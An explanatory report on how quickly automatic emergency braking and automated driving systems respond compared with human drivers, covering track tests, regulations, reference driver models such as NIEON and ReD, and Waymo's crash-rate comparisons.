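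Slow responses can still amplify braking along a line of cars. Human drivers watch several vehicles ahead, while the ACC systems that Makridis and colleagues describe detect only one or occasionally two. When the first car slowed, a line of human drivers absorbed the disturbance, but in a line of ACC cars each car braked harder than the one before. This amplification also depends on the gap setting. With the short setting at about 56 km/h, the ACC car that Li and colleagues tested slowed by an average of 0.43 m/s more than its leader. With the longer setting at about 105 km/h, it slowed by 0.39 m/s less.

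A car that responds slowly can still stay safe by leaving more room. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 120 runs in which Autoware, the open-source driving system, followed a vehicle that pulled away, cruised and then made an emergency stop. Autoware moved off 1.9 to 2.9 seconds after the vehicle ahead, but kept a gap of at least 5.5 seconds while cruising. It always stopped at least 7.4 metres short of the vehicle. On a busy road, other drivers would soon fill a gap of that size.

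### A dummy on a pulley

In August 2026, the YouTube channel TechGeek Tesla pulled a human-shaped dummy into the path of three Teslas running FSD at 37 km/h. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *实测对比：特斯拉FSD v14.3.4行人突发响应仅0.45秒* (2026), the car with an older computer and FSD version 12.6.4 responded in 1.065 seconds. A car with the same computer and the newer v14 Lite took 0.675 seconds, and one with a newer computer and version 14.3.4 took 0.450 seconds.

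At that speed, the difference in response time between the slowest and fastest cars equals 6.3 metres of travel. But IT之家 doesn't report the number of runs, and results from a single car can vary by more than the difference between the three Teslas. In Taylor's much better controlled tests, the Tesla Model Y's results ranged from 0.76 to 1.43 seconds. It is also unclear when the timing started. The article describes the time from recognising the obstacle to responding, which would exclude recognition time, and someone filming the car can't see when its software recognises anything. Newer software and hardware may well respond faster, but this test can't establish by how much.

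### Detecting early and braking late

Some of the delay in AEB can be deliberate. According to Mihalascu, in *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?*, most systems respond in stages, first warning the driver or preparing the brakes. They brake hard only if the driver does nothing and the danger becomes critical, because a driver who has seen the hazard may be about to brake or steer.

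How long a system can wait before braking depends on speed. To stop before a stationary obstacle, a car travelling at speed v with constant deceleration a must start braking by a time to collision of v/(2a). At 50 km/h and 8 m/s², that is 0.87 seconds, while a driver who brakes comfortably at 3 m/s² would start at 2.3 seconds. If the system detects a stopped car 60 metres away, 4.3 seconds before impact, it can wait more than 3 seconds and still prevent the collision. Measuring its reaction time from detection would include that wait and make the system look very slow.

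At higher speeds, a system that waits for the driver to act may brake too late to stop. From 100 km/h, full braking has to start 1.74 seconds before impact, but a driver can still move 2 metres aside in the last 0.82 seconds if the next lane is clear. For almost a second, the system must either brake while the driver might be about to change lanes, or wait and risk being unable to stop in time. An ADS does not face this choice because it plans the steering as well as the braking.

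Deliberate waiting probably does not explain most of the delay in Taylor's tests. A system that waited until the last moment would wait longer at 32 km/h than at 48 km/h, because it needs less time to stop at the lower speed, but nine of the ten cars had longer delays at 48 km/h. For the same time to collision, the dummy is 50% farther away at the higher speed and looks smaller to the camera, so the software may have needed more time to recognise it. Taylor also moved the fence to suit each car and speed, which makes the comparison less exact.

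### How much evidence is enough

An automated system has to decide when it has enough evidence to brake, even with no driver to wait for. Statisticians call a procedure that collects evidence until it reaches a limit a sequential test, and researchers describe human drivers in much the same way. For each new sensor reading x, the software compares how likely that reading would be with and without a real hazard:

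e = ln[p(x | hazard) / p(x | no hazard)]

The software gives each reading a number, which is positive if the reading fits a hazard better than a harmless scene and negative if the reverse is true. It adds these numbers up and brakes when the total reaches a threshold A. If the readings are independent and the probabilities used to calculate the numbers are correct, the chance that a harmless object ever triggers braking is at most e^(−A), where e here is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. When the hazard is real and each reading adds D on average, the software needs about A/D readings to reach the threshold.

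Suppose a sensor delivers 20 readings a second and D is 1.5.

| Chance that a harmless object triggers braking | Threshold A | Average delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.23 s | 3.2 m |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 | 0.38 s | 5.3 m |
| 1 in 10 million | 16.1 | 0.54 s | 7.5 m |

Raising the threshold enough to make false activations a hundred times rarer adds only 0.15 seconds to the delay, or about 2 metres of travel. A sensor that doubles D halves the delay, but a faster processor does not shorten it if the software is still accumulating evidence. If fog halves D, the delay doubles, and a system set to 1 in 100,000 takes 0.77 seconds.

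Track confirmation, which waits for several detections, is a crude version of this test. Both work badly when errors repeat. A shadow that looks like a person in one image will probably look like one in the next, so the total can reach the threshold without any new information. Engineers can set a low threshold for preparing the brakes and a much higher one for an emergency stop.

### Why rare errors cause many false activations

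Even an error rate of 1 in 100,000 can be significant, because cars encounter far more harmless objects than real emergencies. Suppose a car has to classify one object in or near its path every 2 seconds, or 1,800 an hour, and needs emergency braking once every 1,000 hours, or every 50,000 km at an average of 50 km/h.

In 1,000 hours of driving, the software makes 1.8 million decisions and brakes falsely 18 times, or about once every 56 hours. Even if it never misses a real emergency, about 95 percent of its emergency stops are mistakes, and the driver would probably switch the system off.

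To have only one false activation for every ten real emergencies, the error rate would have to fall to 1 in 18 million. With the sensor in the table, reaching that rate takes another 0.17 seconds, in which the car travels 2.4 metres. The assumed numbers affect the result, but under any realistic assumptions harmless objects outnumber emergencies so heavily that a system should not brake at the first sign of danger.

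### Unexpected braking on the road

Regulators learn about false activations mainly from complaints. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022, after 354 owners reported sudden braking in nine months. By May, complaints had risen to 758. The braking happened at highway speeds with driver assistance on, so it did not necessarily come from AEB.

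In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints that their emergency braking had activated with nothing in the way. Honda replied that some customers might not understand the system's limits. In April 2024, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it decides whether to seek a recall, and widened it to about 3 million vehicles.

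Honda recalled about 48,000 Acuras in 2015 because their radar could mistake a metal fence or guard rail for an obstacle while the car followed an accelerating vehicle. Mazda recalled about 35,000 Mazda3s in 2019 because faulty software could apply the brakes with nothing ahead. In October 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after an update to the test version of FSD caused false collision warnings and unexpected braking.

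Complaints cannot give a reliable rate of false braking, because many drivers never report an event and publicity prompts others to do so. But they suggest that production systems make fewer errors than the one in the example. At an error rate of 1 in 100,000, a car driven 300 hours a year would brake falsely about five times a year, and the Teslas would have had more than a million false activations in nine months. The 354 reports would be a very small fraction of that total.

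False activations can also cause rear-end crashes that a slower or less sensitive system would have avoided.

### Rules and ratings

Nearly all new American cars already have AEB, so the dispute is about how well it has to work. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit AEB to nearly all vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes).

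NHTSA issued a binding standard, FMVSS 127, in May 2024. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid contact with a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 100 km/h. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 145 km/h for a vehicle and up to 72 km/h for a pedestrian, and detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

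In one test, which closely resembles the case of the parked van, a child dummy runs out from behind parked vehicles in daylight while the car approaches at 10 to 50 km/h. In November 2024, NHTSA corrected an error in this scenario but rejected other requests from manufacturers, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The industry's main trade association challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and as of April 2026 the case was on hold.

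FMVSS 127 also includes two tests for needless braking. In one, the car drives over a steel roadworks plate, which reflects radar strongly. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. At 80 km/h, the system must not add more than 0.25 g of braking in either test.

The proposal to delay the standard until September 2031 is not yet final. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. In a statement that Perez quotes, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and found it odd that the government was also speeding up the introduction of automated vehicles that rely on automatic braking.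 America's five-star safety ratings were due to include pedestrian AEB from the 2026 model year, but NHTSA postponed this by a year, according to CBT News' *NHTSA delays 5-Star Safety Ratings, new crash prevention rules until 2027*.

European law already requires all new cars to have AEB that responds to vehicles ahead and, from 2026, to pedestrians and cyclists. Euro NCAP, the consumer programme whose scenarios Taylor adapted, has rated AEB since 2014 and added pedestrians in 2016. Its current ratings, introduced in January 2026, score crash avoidance separately from protection in a crash. The tests cover cars, motorcycles, cyclists and pedestrians, and vary details of the standard scenarios, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to score well by preparing for one version.

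### From the track to traffic

Euro NCAP publishes its test procedures, so manufacturers know which dummy it uses, how fast the dummy moves and where it will cross. They can tune their software to these conditions without breaking any rule. A neural network trained to recognise the dummy quickly might take longer to recognise a person carrying an umbrella or pushing a bicycle. Taylor's fence hid the dummy until late, but nothing blocked the view afterwards, and there were no other road users to track.

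Track tests are especially poor at measuring false activations. Engineers would need about 300,000 independent decisions without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that a system makes fewer than one error in 100,000 decisions. Repeating the steel-plate test thousands of times would not produce independent decisions, because each run presents nearly the same scene. Evidence about rare errors has to come from driving through many different harmless situations.

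Ordinary traffic also exposes problems that a few repeated manoeuvres miss. AAA (2025), the American motoring organisation, tested supervised driver assistance in heavy traffic, driving each car for an average of 550 km. Notable events occurred every 5.1 km on average, and the driver had to intervene in 85 percent of them. The most common problem, about every 14 km, was an inadequate response to another vehicle cutting in. These systems steer and keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, so the result does not measure AEB performance. Unlike a test with a dummy on a fixed path, a cut-in requires the software to predict what another driver is about to do.

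## Simulated comparisons with attentive drivers

Engineers can stage only a few dangerous cut-ins on a track, and no fatal crashes. Researchers can study such events safely with counterfactual simulation, in which they replay a real crash or near-crash on a computer with a different driver in one of the vehicles. The other road users usually keep to their original paths. Researchers run the event once with an automated system and once with a reference driver model to compare machine and human in the same situation.

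The result depends on which human driver the model represents. The driver in the original crash is often a poor standard. In the fatal crashes used in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, police reported that many drivers were impaired, and others may have been drowsy or distracted. A machine could do better than these drivers without responding faster than a sober, attentive person. Modeling an attentive driver removes the effects of impairment and distraction, leaving the speed and quality of the response to compare.

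### The two driver models in UN Regulation 157

Cars with automated lane keeping must comply with UN Regulation 157 before they can drive themselves on European motorways. An annex contains two models of a "competent and careful" driver to help authorities decide which collisions such a driver could have prevented. The models cover three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower one, or the vehicle ahead brakes. In both models, the driver can brake but not steer.

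One model uses a fixed delay. In a cut-in, the simulated driver does not react while the other vehicle stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its own lane. Once the vehicle moves further out, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds before braking. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds, and deceleration then builds up to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds.

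The delay of 1.15 seconds is the same however quickly the other vehicle moves. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.8 metres wide, the side of that car is 0.475 metres from the lane marking when the delay starts. If the car drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s, it is 0.1 metres over the marking when the model starts to brake. At 1.5 m/s, it is 1.25 metres over, which is more than two thirds of its width.

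The other model predicts the paths of both vehicles and calculates two scores between 0 and 1, one for a lack of defensive driving and one for an imminent collision. While the collision score is zero, the model brakes in proportion to the first score, up to a comfortable 4 m/s². Once the collision score rises above zero, the model can brake at up to 6 m/s².

### Tests on 38 near-crashes

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both models on 38 cut-ins recorded in the SHRP 2 project. In every case, the driver had braked and avoided a collision. The researchers reconstructed the vehicles' movements from video, removed the driver's braking by holding the car's speed constant, and simulated each model's response. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision.

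| | Real drivers | Fixed-delay model | Graded-threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in which the driver or model braked | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking, compared with real drivers | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other vehicle was still in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Collisions | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The fixed-delay model braked later than the real driver in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked. If the car cutting in is 10 m/s slower, the gap shrinks by 5 metres during a half-second delay, while matching its speed by braking at 7.6 m/s² takes about 9.5 metres. In all three collisions, the other vehicle moved sideways quickly, which is when a fixed delay does the most harm.

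The graded-threat model braked more than 2 seconds before the real driver in five events, and in one event it braked for a car two lanes away. In recordings of everyday traffic on German motorways, Mattas and colleagues had already found that the model often braked for vehicles that never crossed the lane marking.

The real drivers' perfect record is partly due to the researchers leaving out crashes. The effect is probably small, because only 3 of the original 685 events were crashes. The researchers also left out events in which distraction played a part or the driver steered instead of braking. On the other hand, two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and the project identified most near-crashes by harsh braking or swerving, so drivers who slowed early and gently rarely appear. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the sample is closer to average drivers, or slightly worse ones, than to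 careful ones. A model of a careful driver should therefore brake sooner than these drivers did.

The way the researchers timed braking may exaggerate how late the fixed-delay model brakes. They counted a real driver as braking once deceleration reached only 0.2 m/s², which can happen when the driver lifts off the accelerator. Moving the foot to the brake then takes another 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. That could account for part of the half-second difference, but not for the three collisions.

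Errors in either direction affect whether an automated system is approved. If the fixed-delay model collides, an authority may excuse the system for a crash that ordinary volunteers avoided. The graded-threat model can make the standard too strict. For example, a car may drift slightly toward the lane marking, straighten, and cut in sharply two seconds later. The model may avoid a collision because it slowed at the harmless drift, which a careful person would have ignored.

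A claim that a machine "beats a human" therefore means little unless it specifies which human. The typical AEB car in Taylor's track tests would stop from 50 km/h in 26.9 metres. That is about 6 metres shorter than the 32.7 metres given by the fixed-delay model's timing and braking, but about 6 metres longer than the 20.8 metres needed by a driver who responds in the 0.63 seconds of Waymo's formula and brakes at 8 m/s². UN Regulation 157 does not apply its model to pedestrians, so this comparison only illustrates how much the standards differ.

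### The newest UN rules

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules for automated driving in general. They require an automated system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must support this with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads (UN News, 2026). The January draft also required systems to be free from "unreasonable safety risk" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026).

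The regulation, which will be number 185, is not yet in force. A notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gives the countries party to the underlying agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

The new rules do not specify which human driver model to use. A proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the competent and careful driver as a "general concept" and calls for manufacturers to explain how they apply it. They may use a reference driver model, data on how people drive, or both, and none of these is preferred in advance. This avoids writing another flawed model into law, but two manufacturers could meet the same requirement by comparing their systems with very different drivers. Officials are still working out the practical details, and a British paper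 from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, notes that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment instructions.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's reference model is NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. It uses the rate at which surprising evidence builds up to predict when this driver would respond, with separate statistics for different kinds of conflict. Deceleration then rises to 8.3 m/s² in 0.28 seconds, less than half the time the fixed-delay UN model takes to reach full braking.

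NIEON can also swerve while braking, with a sideways acceleration of up to 6.4 m/s². Waymo took this limit from near-crashes in recorded driving. For each conflict, Waymo simulates braking alone and braking with a swerve to either side, and rules out swerves that leave the road or hit a fixed object.

Kusano and colleagues describe how Waymo uses the model to set a pass mark for its driving software in simulated emergencies. Waymo has also used a model of an attentive driver to assess its vehicle's response in a real crash in Santa Monica.

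### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo first published its comparison with NIEON in 2022. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, which SAE International published in April 2026, reports the same main results. They therefore describe the software Waymo had in service in 2022, not its current robotaxi.

The comparison starts from 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and vehicle data, without knowing who would use the results or why. Waymo then excluded heavy vehicles, roads with speed limits above 45 mph (72 km/h) and places its vehicles could not drive, which left 72 crashes.

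Waymo's system replaced one driver at a time, so some crashes were simulated twice. In 52 simulations it replaced the initiator, the road user whose surprising action started the conflict. In the other 39 it replaced the responder, who had to react to that action. Waymo ran NIEON only in the 16 simulations where its own system had to brake or steer urgently.

| Outcome | Simulations |
|---|---|
| System replaced the initiator, and no conflict arose | 52 |
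| System replaced the responder, and no urgent action was necessary | 20 |
| Conflict arose, and both the system and NIEON prevented a collision | 10 |
| Conflict arose, and only the system prevented a collision | 2 |
| Conflict arose, and both collided | 4 |
| Another vehicle hit the system's car from behind | 3 |

In the 16 conflicts, Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions and NIEON, the simulated attentive driver, prevented 10. Compared with the original crashes, the system reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93 percent and NIEON by 84 percent. The estimated risk remaining with the system was therefore less than half that remaining with NIEON.

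The system outperformed NIEON only at intersections. Both prevented a collision in all seven conflicts that involved pedestrians, cyclists or head-on encounters. In the six collisions that NIEON did not prevent, another vehicle turned left across its path. In three of these, NIEON had not begun to brake or steer before the impact. Waymo attributes its system's better performance mainly to responding earlier.

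The two extra collisions that Waymo's system prevented are weak evidence by themselves that it outperforms NIEON. If chance decided which of them avoided the collision in those two cases, Waymo's system would be favoured both times with a probability of 1 in 4. The injury estimates are stronger evidence because the system had a lower injury risk than NIEON in all six left-turn cases, which would happen by chance with a probability of only 1 in 64. But six similar crashes in one Arizona city cannot show how large the advantage is elsewhere or in other kinds of conflict.

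### How much conflict avoidance contributed

In 72 of the 91 simulations, Waymo's system avoided the fatal crash without urgent braking or steering. These 72 include every case in which it replaced the initiator and 20 of the 36 avoidable cases in which it replaced the responder. Its faster response prevented only two collisions that an attentive driver in the same position would not have.

The initiator results mostly reflect ordinary good driving. The original drivers had made mistakes such as running red lights or failing to give way, and Waymo let its software drive normally rather than making it repeat them. The simulations also include only crashes that people caused, so they can't be used to estimate how often an automated vehicle might create conflicts of its own, for example by stopping unexpectedly.

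The 20 responder cases are harder to interpret because an early response can remove the need for urgent action. Waymo counted braking as urgent only above about 0.5 g, and steering only when the car turned faster than 8.3 degrees per second. If a pedestrian steps out 27 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, a machine that responds in half a second can stop by braking at just under 0.5 g, which would count as conflict avoidance. A driver who responds in 1 second has to brake at about 0.75 g, which would count as collision avoidance.

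Fast sensing and computing, as well as caution, may therefore have helped the system avoid some of the 20 collisions. Waymo attributes the avoidance to the system noticing the other road user early enough to act without urgency. The simulations did not run NIEON in these cases, so they do not show how many an attentive driver would also have avoided.

### Design choices in the Waymo comparison

All four researchers worked for Waymo, which also supplied the driving software, the simulator and the human model. The outside reconstruction limits one source of bias, but other researchers would need access to Waymo's system to repeat the comparison.

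Waymo uses simulation because fatal crashes are too rare to measure directly in a small fleet. In 2019, its vehicles drove 6.1 million miles (9.8 million kilometres) autonomously and had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, all with a low risk of injury. This record provided almost no evidence of how the system would handle a potentially fatal crash.

The simulator reproduces the sensors' range, field of view and measurement noise, and Waymo checked it against measurements from a real vehicle. The simulations did not include failures of individual components. The reconstructions also left out most of the surrounding traffic, such as a passing truck that could hide a turning car or a vehicle in the next lane that could block a swerve. Waymo used a single reconstruction of each crash, although the evidence is often consistent with a range of speeds and positions.

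Waymo was more cautious about computing delay. It set every software module to its 95th-percentile running time, which the module exceeds in only 5 percent of cases. If five modules varied independently, all of them would be this slow at once in about 3 of every 10 million cycles. The true figure is probably higher because busy scenes tend to slow several modules together, but the setting still makes the system slower than usual. The setting excludes the rarest and longest delays, which Waymo tries to prevent through separate hardware and software requirements.

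NIEON uses one typical response time for each conflict. Real attentive drivers vary, so some would have responded soon enough to avoid the two collisions that only Waymo's system prevented, and others would have had more collisions than NIEON did. Waymo presents the single value as a demonstration and suggests later versions could represent other levels of performance.

It also acknowledges that no real person is as consistently attentive as NIEON. Waymo chose this demanding standard because drivers in serious crashes are often drunk, drowsy or distracted, and it did not think narrowly beating them was a worthwhile goal.

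The human model, NIEON, starts each conflict at the same speed and position as Waymo's system. Waymo designed the comparison this way so that any difference in outcome would come from the emergency response alone. In one case, the original driver had been travelling just below the speed limit and Waymo's system at the limit. NIEON started at the higher speed, failed to slow down in time, and had a slightly higher injury risk than the original driver.

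Starting the simulated human at the system's speed helps a driver who would have been speeding and hurts one who would have slowed down. Near the parked van, slowing by just 3 km/h can offset a slower response. With braking at 8 m/s², a driver who has slowed from 50 to 47 km/h and responds in 0.63 seconds stops in 18.9 metres, while a machine that responds in 0.5 seconds needs 19.0 metres from 50 km/h. NIEON cannot represent this driver unless Waymo's system also slows down.

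### A model that keeps revising its plan

NIEON predicts when a driver will respond and then carries out a preset manoeuvre. People must mark when surprising evidence begins and when the conflict becomes clear. In 2026, Waymo and Delft University of Technology published a model that selects both the timing and the type of response, and can revise its response as the situation develops. Waymo calls it ReD, for Reference Driver. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

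Active inference is a neuroscience theory that living things act to keep their experiences close to what they expect and prefer. For a driver, this means making progress, staying in the lane, and avoiding harsh manoeuvres and collisions. ReD starts with a plan that serves these aims and repeatedly predicts how the other vehicle might move. It assumes that other vehicles will mostly obey the rules, but relaxes this assumption when one starts to break them.

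At each step, the model adds up evidence that its current plan is failing. In simplified form,

E(t) = E(t − 1) + λB(t)

where E is the accumulated evidence, B is how badly the current plan is likely to turn out, and λ sets how quickly the evidence builds up. When E reaches a threshold, the model compares a limited number of new plans and chooses the one with the best expected outcome. If that plan also starts to fail, the process repeats.

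In one simulation with the ReD model, two cars travel at 54 km/h, 1.5 seconds apart, and the front car suddenly brakes. The model takes 0.6 seconds to detect the change because the image of the car ahead at first grows too slowly for a person to notice. Evidence then builds up for another 0.6 seconds, and moving the foot to the brake takes 0.2 seconds, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds. NIEON would give only a total, not the time for each stage.

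### How well ReD matches people

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to fit human behaviour in two situations. In 896 simulations of rear-end conflicts, the model took longer to respond at greater following distances, much as people do. They also recreated the simulator experiment by Johnson and colleagues, in which an oncoming car drifts toward the driver's lane. When the oncoming car headed down the middle of the lane, the model crashed in 82 percent of runs, compared with 86 percent for people.

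A Canadian simulator study provided a harder test because the model had not been tuned on its scenario. A car turned right at a red light into the participant's lane, either after waiting at the line or without stopping. With no further adjustment, the model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the participants'. Like the participants, the model usually avoided the car that had waited and often hit the one that had not.

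The model's response times varied less than people's, and it did not reproduce how people's steering times changed with the oncoming car's path. About a tenth of the Canadian participants hit the rolling car without any visible reaction, perhaps because they were distracted, and the model does not represent distraction.

Schumann and colleagues also removed parts of the model one at a time. Without the gradual build-up of evidence, the model responded much sooner and avoided every collision with the rolling car. But when an oncoming car came only partly into its lane, this quicker version usually crashed. It braked to a halt before the other car's path was clear, and then could not steer aside. The full model waited, detected the gap near the shoulder and usually avoided a collision. An automated system with faster sensors and computers could make the same mistake if it commits to a manoeuvre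 before it can predict the other car's path.

Removing the uncertainty from the model's predictions also made it steer sooner, and it then avoided every oncoming car. Schumann and colleagues warn, as Johnson and colleagues do, that this worked only because the oncoming car never turned back.

These tests show only that ReD resembles the people in the experiments, which does not establish it as the benchmark for a "careful and competent" driver that Waymo describes. Some of those people crashed, and the model reproduces many of their crashes. An automated system would easily beat ReD if it avoided half the collisions with the car heading down the middle of the lane, but it would still crash in many of those encounters.

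Because ReD is also meant to represent anticipation, researchers could eventually use it to test whether a careful person would have slowed beside the parked van. The published comparisons with people cover only emergencies involving one other vehicle, which does not react to the driver. Schumann and colleagues note that the model still needs to represent how people perceive a pedestrian stepping into the road, as well as the effects of darkness, glare and bad weather.

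Waymo has released the research code under a licence for non-commercial uses such as research, teaching and scientific publication. Outsiders can repeat the simulations, change the hand-set values and test the model on new data, such as the cut-ins that Olleja and colleagues used. The release covers only the human model, so to check whether Waymo's vehicles outperform it, outsiders would also need the company's driving software and sensor simulator, or detailed records of how its vehicles behaved in each test.

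## Crash rates of automated vehicles in service

Waymo reports its crashes to NHTSA and publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate without access to its software. Unlike the simulation results, this rate comes from real traffic, but it depends on everything the vehicle does, not just how quickly it responds.

### The Insurance Institute's comparison

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in four urban areas between 2021 and 2024. It excluded freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

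Counting the same kinds of crash for automated vehicles and human drivers was difficult. For most of the study period, NHTSA required operators of automated vehicles to report any physical contact, while people often don't report even a costly crash. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports from all operators, which described 977 separate incidents. They removed about a quarter because no real crash took place, a person was driving, or the incident happened off public roads. For the remaining 736, they read the operator's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

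Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over 50 million miles (80 million kilometres), compared with 4.06 per million miles for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent.

| Urban area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
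| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

Two crashes are too few to give a meaningful rate for Austin. The San Francisco result may understate the difference, because the human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the denser city.

Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 16 percent of the "no" crashes, 42 percent of the "maybe" crashes and 68 percent of the "yes" crashes. They conclude that their count is, if anything, too high. But those percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. If Waymo's driverless crashes rose by the same proportion, its crash rate would still be 64 percent below the human rate.

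In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the federal crash reporting system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion of automated fleets. Operators file duplicate reports and sometimes redact the entire description of a crash, and "minor damage" can mean anything from a scratched bumper to a broken rear window. The database also doesn't distinguish a person steering the car remotely from one giving it advice. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for one record per crash and for monthly mileage by location, which operators do not have to report.

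### Waymo's own analysis

Waymo reports that its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also 82 percent less frequent, and those with a serious injury or a death were 95 percent less frequent. The counts include injuries to anyone in the crash, regardless of who was at fault.

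The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the counties where Waymo operates, including drunk and distracted drivers. One of Waymo's two adjustments to this group's crash rate adds injury crashes never reported to police, which NHTSA estimates at 32 percent of the total. Without this addition, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's reduction 74 percent. The airbag comparison does not include this adjustment.

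Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. In San Francisco, this helps raise the rate for human drivers to 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues calculated. Unreported crashes account for a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from comparing Waymo with drivers in the dense city instead of the whole urban area. Waymo calculates that its cars have 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while the institute calculates 76 percent fewer.

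Neither analysis shows much about deaths. The human drivers in the institute's study had about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so Waymo's record of none in 50 million miles could easily be luck. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

### Other operators

The crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged reportable include 50 by Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company that stopped driverless service in October 2023, and 10 by Zoox. Some of these happened with a safety driver on board. Neither company published the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Zoox's ten crashes would be a quarter of the human rate if its vehicles had driven 10 million miles, but two and a half times the human rate if they had driven 1 million. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (December 2025), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues,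 who work for Waymo, say that only Waymo had released enough data for a rigorous analysis.

Evidence on Tesla's robotaxis is especially thin. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, published in a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) argues that crashes of the company's robotaxis and of cars using supervised FSD have risen faster than the miles driven. The supervised figures reflect a human driver and the software working together, so they don't give a crash rate for either alone.

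Researchers can still study the mix of crashes without knowing the mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes from all operators with a national sample of police-reported ones. A language model classified each crash from the operator's description. The share of automated vehicles' crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on which crashes Jang counted as serious enough to report. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46. This method can't show whether Cruise or Zoox vehicles crashed more or less often than human drivers.

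### Results by crash type

If faster responses explain Waymo's low crash rate, the reduction should be largest in crashes where another road user does something sudden in front of the car, and small in single-vehicle crashes and those where another vehicle hits the car from behind. The table compares Waymo's injury crashes with the number expected at the human rate. The last column gives the institute's result for all reportable crashes.

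| Crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Difference | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% | −61% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% | −85% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | −76% (one crash) |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% | +19% (three crashes) |
| Side contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% | −77% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% | −70% |

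The categories do not match exactly. For example, the institute's figure in the first row covers all side-impact and angled crashes.

Waymo's intersection record seems to support the argument that faster response prevents crashes, although part of the reduction comes from not causing them. In a typical collision between two human drivers, one creates the conflict and the other has to respond. A car that never ran a red light or failed to give way, but responded no better than a human driver, would therefore have about half as many of these crashes. Waymo's reduction is far larger. Even if other drivers created the conflict in all 15 of its intersection crashes, that is 93 percent fewer than the 202 crashes of that kind expected.

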